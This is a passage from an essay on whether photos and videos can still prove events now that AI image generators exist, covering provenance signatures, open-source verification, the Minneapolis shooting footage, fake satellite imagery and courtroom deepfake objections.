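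C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the signed footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation checks the record, removes the details that identify the defender and signs the result. This protects the defender as long as the organisation keeps its own files secure. A court that receives the footage must then rely on the organisation for whatever the removed details would have shown. Investigators of war crimes already depend on intermediaries in a similar way.

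### Whether a signed record is testimony

Rini feared that a recording would become no better evidence than the word of the person who presents it. A signed record might prevent this by restoring the causal link that made photographs good evidence, or it might only add another party the viewer has to trust.

A provenance record can be seen as testimony because viewers cannot inspect the phone that produced it. They have to trust that the manufacturer built the phone to sign only what its sensor registered, and that the authorities behind the certificate did their job. The standard's vocabulary also suggests testimony, with its assertions and its signers who attest to things. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust decisions on the signer's identity, which is also how people decide whether to believe a witness. The vocabulary alone proves little, though, because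 a phone that fills in a field about its camera is not telling anyone anything in the ordinary sense.

Walton's test gives a different result. If the van had been blue, the phone would have signed a picture of a blue van, whatever the passer-by or the manufacturer believed. The manufacturer has no belief about the van, so viewers don't rely on anyone's word about its colour. They trust the manufacturer about the phone, but they see the colour in the picture. The jurors in *Taylor* were in the same position with the film of the bank robbery.

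This seems the better account of a record made at capture. The signature gives the viewer a reason to think that a file is the kind of picture that depends on the scene, which is the recognition that Cohen and Meskin's account requires. It doesn't create or strengthen that dependence, which was there as soon as light reached the sensor. Viewers do have to rely on manufacturers and certificate authorities, but this is more like the reliance on a thermometer factory that Habgood-Coote described than like believing a witness.

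Other parts of the same record are testimony in the full sense. The editing program notes the crop automatically, but the caption and the editor's judgement that the crop leaves out nothing important are testimony. If the passer-by adds a signed statement that she took the picture outside the bakery, the statement is as credible as she is. The wrong sources that LeeYouk's creators attached are also testimony. To sort the entries, a viewer can ask whether each one would have changed if the facts had been different but everyone's beliefs had stayed the same.

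The Nikon episode tests both accounts. On the causal account, a genuine photograph taken with a Z6III in early September 2025 carries the same information about its scene as it did before the revocation. But Nikon withdrew the assurance that had let strangers recognise the picture as a photograph, so its owner now has to find a witness or vouch for it herself. The signed record had let viewers trust the picture without relying on her, but only while Nikon vouched for the record.

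A manufacturer's signature also provides some of the independence that Rini valued, because a phone company normally has no stake in whether a van hit a bicycle. That independence is lost when the signer is a party to the dispute, such as a police force that controls the signing keys for its own body cameras.

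## Whether events can still be overseen through imagery

A police force that controls its own body cameras also decides which recordings the public sees, so anyone checking its account of an event often depends on a bystander's phone. This kind of oversight takes four steps: somebody records the event, the recording reaches people who aren't controlled by those it shows, those people establish where and when it was made, and a court, prosecutor, parliament or other institution acts on it.

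Any of these steps could already fail before image generators existed, because police could seize a phone or a platform could delete a video. Generated recordings add new ways to fail. Officials can cite deepfakes as a reason to keep cameras out. A genuine clip has to compete for attention with fakes of the same event, and a forger can now supply many of the details that used to tie a clip to a place and time. The accused can also ask a court to rule out fabrication first. Failure at the last step discourages filming, because a witness who expects nobody to believe her has less reason to take the risk. It also gives officials who expect her to be disbelieved less reason to behave well, much as Rini argued about speakers.

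### How investigators verify a clip

Open-source investigators are journalists, researchers and volunteers who work from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts and satellite pictures. Suppose one of them receives a video of the red van on the kerb, reposted by an anonymous account.

She first looks for the earliest copy, usually by searching the web for still frames from the video. If the same clip was online three years ago, the caption is false and she can stop. If not, the earliest upload is still the most useful, because it has been compressed the least and may lead her to the person who filmed it.

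Next she works out the location by comparing the bakery's sign, the roofline and the shape of the kerb with street-level and satellite pictures until enough details match to rule out a similar street.

Shadows help with the time. If a lamp post of height h casts a shadow of length d on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, e, satisfies

tan(e) = h / d

If a five-metre post in a picture casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun was about 27 degrees above the horizon. The sun is at that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. An investigator can then use tables of the sun's position to find the clock time for any given date. The sun's position isn't enough to determine the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates a year, such as around 20 April and 23 August. Weather records, roadworks and posters in shop windows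 can narrow it down. She then looks for other recordings of the same moment and for people who were there.

These checks were developed mainly to catch old or mislabelled footage, and some are much weaker against a newly generated clip. The search for an earlier copy will find nothing, since there isn't one. The location will match if the forger started from a real photograph of the street. The buildings' shadows will also be right if that photograph was taken at the right hour, although the added van needs a shadow consistent with them. Wu and colleagues note that a generator with web search can also put the correct weather into a scene.

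A forger finds it hardest to control what lies outside the file, which means the witnesses and the other cameras.

### Two clips and one possible forger

How much a second recording adds depends on whether the same person could have forged both. In the insurer's example, one clip with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised the probability of the accident from 0.1 to about 0.53.

Suppose a second clip with the same ratio comes from someone with no connection to the first sender. Both ratios then multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9:

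(1 / 9) × 10 × 10 ≈ 11.1

which is a probability of about 0.92. The multiplication is valid only if the clips are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the accident happened, the arrival of one clip tells us nothing more about whether the other will arrive. Otherwise, the second ratio has to take the first clip into account:

P(V₂ | V₁, E) / P(V₂ | V₁, not-E)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the two clips and E is the accident. If one person may have made both clips, the denominator is large, because someone who has faked one angle can easily fake another. Suppose a second clip follows 80 per cent of the time if the accident happened and 70 per cent of the time if it didn't. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the probability rises only from 0.53 to 0.56.

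An investigator has to count sources rather than files. Ten accounts that repost one video count as one source, and so do two angles sent by the same stranger. Even independent cameras may all miss what happened just before the shouting, because bystanders tend to start filming when they hear it.

### A shooting that many people filmed

Shortly after 9 a.m. on 24 January 2026, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. By 11:31 a.m. the Department of Homeland Security had posted a statement saying that he had "approached" officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. The department's secretary, Kristi Noem, described him as "brandishing" a weapon.

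FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) compares these statements with what several news organisations found in bystanders' videos. The Minnesota *Star Tribune* reviewed more than six videos along with eyewitness accounts. The footage shows Pretti holding a phone, apparently filming. Officers pepper-spray him and force him to the ground, and one of them takes a gun from his waistband. By the *Washington Post*'s timing, the first of about ten shots came less than a second after that officer emerged with the gun. In one clip, an officer asks where the gun is, and another answers that he has it. None of the analyses found a moment when Pretti held the gun. The videos do support one part of the official account, that he was armed. The city's police chief said he had a permit.

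Altered pictures of the same moment were soon spreading. One shows something like a handgun in Pretti's right hand. PolitiFact traced it to an AI tool and thinks a user may have asked the tool to "enhance" a screenshot. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) rejected another, a still to which enhancement had added a sharply drawn hand with a wedding band. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), a third shows an officer with no head, yet Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor.

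Software that enhances a blurred frame invents detail, as the phone did with the smear on the van's number plate. In Minneapolis, the invented detail was the one in dispute, and the people who shared the enhanced frame may have believed it was a clearer version of real evidence.

The altered pictures did not make the official account believable, because anyone could still watch the original videos, which several people had filmed from different places. This is good evidence that oversight through imagery still worked in January 2026, at least up to the third step. But it was an easy case, in daylight on a city street, with many phones out and national newsrooms ready to compare the clips frame by frame. FactCheck.org also cautioned that the public videos might not show Pretti's earlier dealings with the officers. The department told NBC News that several agents' body cameras had recorded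 video, but it had not released any, so the agency under scrutiny held the only recordings of anything important that bystanders missed.

The fourth step has gone far more slowly. The Justice Department refused for months to share its evidence with Minnesota's investigators and handed over a substantial part only in July, according to a source quoted in the Minnesota Star Tribune (*Feds quietly share evidence in Good and Pretti shootings with Minnesota investigators*, 2026). On 1 October, *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026) described the investigations as far from over. Alex Pretti's parents were still asking federal authorities for evidence on 27 October (Keller and Thompson, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*, 2026). His father had said in an August statement that "the videos are pretty clear" and that the family wanted accountability (MPR News, *The fatal shooting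 of Alex Pretti*). Federal authorities were able to delay sharing evidence without persuading anyone that the videos were fake.

### A fake picture of real damage

Early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, fake satellite pictures of a damaged American base in Bahrain appeared in Iranian media. Someone had apparently made them by running Google Earth pictures through Google's AI. Genuine satellite pictures later showed different damage to the base, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

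Exposing a fake picture removes one piece of evidence for an event but doesn't show whether the event happened. Something had hit the base, so a reader who trusted the fake was right by luck, while one who learned only that it was fake could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the base was untouched. Somebody had to publish a real picture to show that it had been hit.

Governments can influence whether that happens. In spring 2026, Planet, a company that sells satellite pictures, blocked the release of its Middle East imagery at the Trump administration's request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). A government may have military reasons for asking, but while the block lasts, outsiders have fewer ways to check a fake like the one from Bahrain.

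### One day of image generation in Google Earth

Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public material, told NPR that satellite pictures had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake. A company or institution usually controls them, and few people could imitate a picture taken from hundreds of miles up. Investigators check other pictures against Google Earth in particular.

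On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth. A user could zoom in on a place, click "create image" and type a request. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) suggested restoring the ruins of Pompeii or filling an empty lot in Tokyo with shops. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other things, and told NPR that the tool refused none of his requests. NPR's reporters used it to produce a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists placed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

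Google withdrew the feature the next day. In a statement quoted in Schenck's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026), the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth and promised stronger safeguards before any return. In its defence, Google said each picture carried a watermark and generated pictures never appeared in the main map for other users, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). One well-known account that follows military news had called the damage to the credibility of satellite imagery "immediate, catastrophic".

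That claim seems too strong. The main map was unchanged, so anyone who doubted a screenshot of a missile silo could look at the same spot in Google Earth. This check doesn't work for news, because Google Earth's pictures are often months or years old. The genuine map would show no fire on Kharg Island whether or not the island was burning. A doubter would need a picture taken that day, probably from a company such as Planet. Godin complained that the feature made forgery faster. Removing the button helped only partly, because a forger can still copy a view from Google Earth and edit it elsewhere, as somebody seems to have done with the base in Bahrain.

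The Federation of American Scientists raises a concern that would remain even if the feature were gone. Mapping companies already hide sensitive places, usually by blurring them, but the blur shows where they are. In 2018 the Russian service Yandex revealed the exact locations of more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey by blurring them. Analysts could then look for a clear picture from a provider in another country. If a company instead used a generator to replace a new silo with ordinary farmland, an analyst would see no reason to look further. The federation doesn't say that any company has used a generator this way, though it reports that a Dutch company once sold it a doctored picture of an air base.

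Comparing images from different satellite companies is still the best protection. Like comparing bystanders' videos, it works because the sources are independent, so three companies count as three sources only if no single government can get all of them to make the same change. Old pictures help too, because a company can alter its current image of a site but not the copy an analyst saved last year.

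### A general claim of fabrication before the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, often committed in places where witnesses have died or fled. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan, over alleged executions that videos on social media appeared to show. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* examines what the court should do when an accused person objects that AI may have made or altered such a video, an objection the article calls synthetic doubt. When the article was published, no chamber of the court had ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind, so the article tests its proposal on past cases by analogy.

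A one-sentence objection of this kind can take months to answer. The prosecution may need the original file, the phone, platform records and a laboratory report, and each side may want its own expert. A court that demanded all this for every video would run very long trials and lose evidence whose collectors couldn't afford the work. Local journalists, displaced witnesses and victims' groups are the least able to pay. But the article also points out that a defence team with no expert may be unable to challenge a video that really is suspicious.

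It proposes a three-stage test. In the first stage, the party offering the video explains where it came from, how it was collected and stored, and any known AI processing. The detail required depends on how much the case relies on the video. A missing provenance signature doesn't normally affect the assessment at this stage, since few people in war zones have cameras that add one.

The objector must then give a concrete reason to doubt this particular video, such as two conflicting versions or a detector's alert about a specific section of the file. Pointing out that deepfakes exist is not enough. If the objector gives a concrete reason, the judges respond in proportion to it. They might ask only for a better copy and the collector's notes, or they might appoint an expert, give the video less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

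The second stage has to comply with a rule in the court's founding treaty that forbids placing on the accused any "reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The article argues that having to give a reason doesn't mean having to prove anything, just as an existing rule requires a defendant to give notice of an alibi without obliging him to prove his innocence. If the defence can't give a reason because the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering disclosure before they reject the objection. An objector has to do less under this requirement than under the American draft Rule 901(c).

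The proposal would screen out the weakest objections, but it may let through more than it is meant to. Its examples of concrete reasons include a missing original, unexplained compression and a broken chain of custody. As the article acknowledges, genuine war footage commonly has all three defects after passing through a messaging service and a few reposts. A competent lawyer could therefore get an objection to most bystander videos past the second stage, and only the judges' restraint at the third would prevent the delay. It would be better to ask whether a defect is more common in fakes than in genuine footage from similar places. A missing original usually isn't, so it gives little reason to suspect fabrication, whereas two versions in which the commander says different things give more.

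### Deepfakes as an argument against cameras in court

Institutions can also use the threat of fakes to prevent recording altogether. In early June 2026 Robert Conrad, secretary of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the US federal courts, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose two bills on courtroom cameras. He argued that deepfakes of federal proceedings could harm witnesses' reputations, inflame threats against judges and help criminals commit fraud. ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras* lists the older objections in the same letter, including intimidated jurors, threats to a fair trial and the cost of refitting courtrooms.

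The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced both bills on 18 June. One would let the presiding judge in any federal court allow cameras. The other would require the Supreme Court to televise its open sessions unless a majority of the justices found that this would violate someone's right to due process. The sponsors are Chuck Grassley and Senator Durbin, who had displayed the altered frame from Minneapolis. They argue for openness in the committee's *Judiciary Committee Advances Bipartisan Legislation to Shine Light on Federal Court Proceedings*, where Grassley says cameras would increase confidence in the legal system.

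The Des Moines Register's *Grassley is right. Federal courts should allow cameras* (2026) describes the sentencing of Ian Roberts, the city's former schools superintendent, in a federal court in Des Moines. Roberts spoke for about fifteen minutes, but the court had banned all electronic devices, so anyone who wasn't in the room has to rely on reporters' notes for how he looked and sounded.

Conrad's argument about deepfakes is a weak reason to ban every camera. A forger doesn't need courtroom footage to fake a judge who has been filmed elsewhere. If someone did circulate a fake of the Roberts hearing, an official video would be the quickest way to refute it. A transcript would expose invented words, but not an invented sneer or a changed tone of voice. The argument is stronger for witnesses who aren't public figures, because a broadcast could give a forger their faces and voices for the first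 time. The bill covering federal courts in general already addresses part of this problem by protecting the identities of witnesses and jurors. Conrad's other objections, which don't involve AI, may be sound.

### Who can still prove that something happened

One of two plausible expectations is that investigators with archives and good methods will keep most of their power. Their best checks use evidence from outside the file, and a better generator can't create an independent witness. The Minneapolis videos support this view, as does the Google Earth episode, in which a handful of researchers and reporters got Google to withdraw a product within a day.

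On the second view, the ability to prove that events happened passes to states, platforms and large news organisations. They own the archives, run the satellites and body cameras, and have audiences who will believe them when they say a recording is real. The same two cases give this view some support. National newsrooms did much of the published analysis of the Minneapolis footage, and the researchers who protested against Google's feature did so because they depend on Google's map and had no comparable map of their own.

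The first expectation seems closer to the truth for events that many unconnected people film. Comparing several independent clips offsets much of the doubt about each one, and doesn't require a company's permission. The second fits events that few people film or that only a satellite can see. In those cases, an investigator's skill helps little without a reference picture, which a company or government can refuse to provide. Even in Minneapolis, state investigators waited months for federal evidence. Smaller groups could protect themselves by saving their own copies of satellite pictures and using suppliers in several countries, but many can't afford to.

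People who have a single recording and a powerful opponent lose the most. For example, a prisoner's relative may receive one shaky video of a guard beating the prisoner, filmed by another inmate who is afraid to be named. A large newspaper could send a reporter to find another witness, but the relative can't, and the only other camera in the corridor may belong to the prison.
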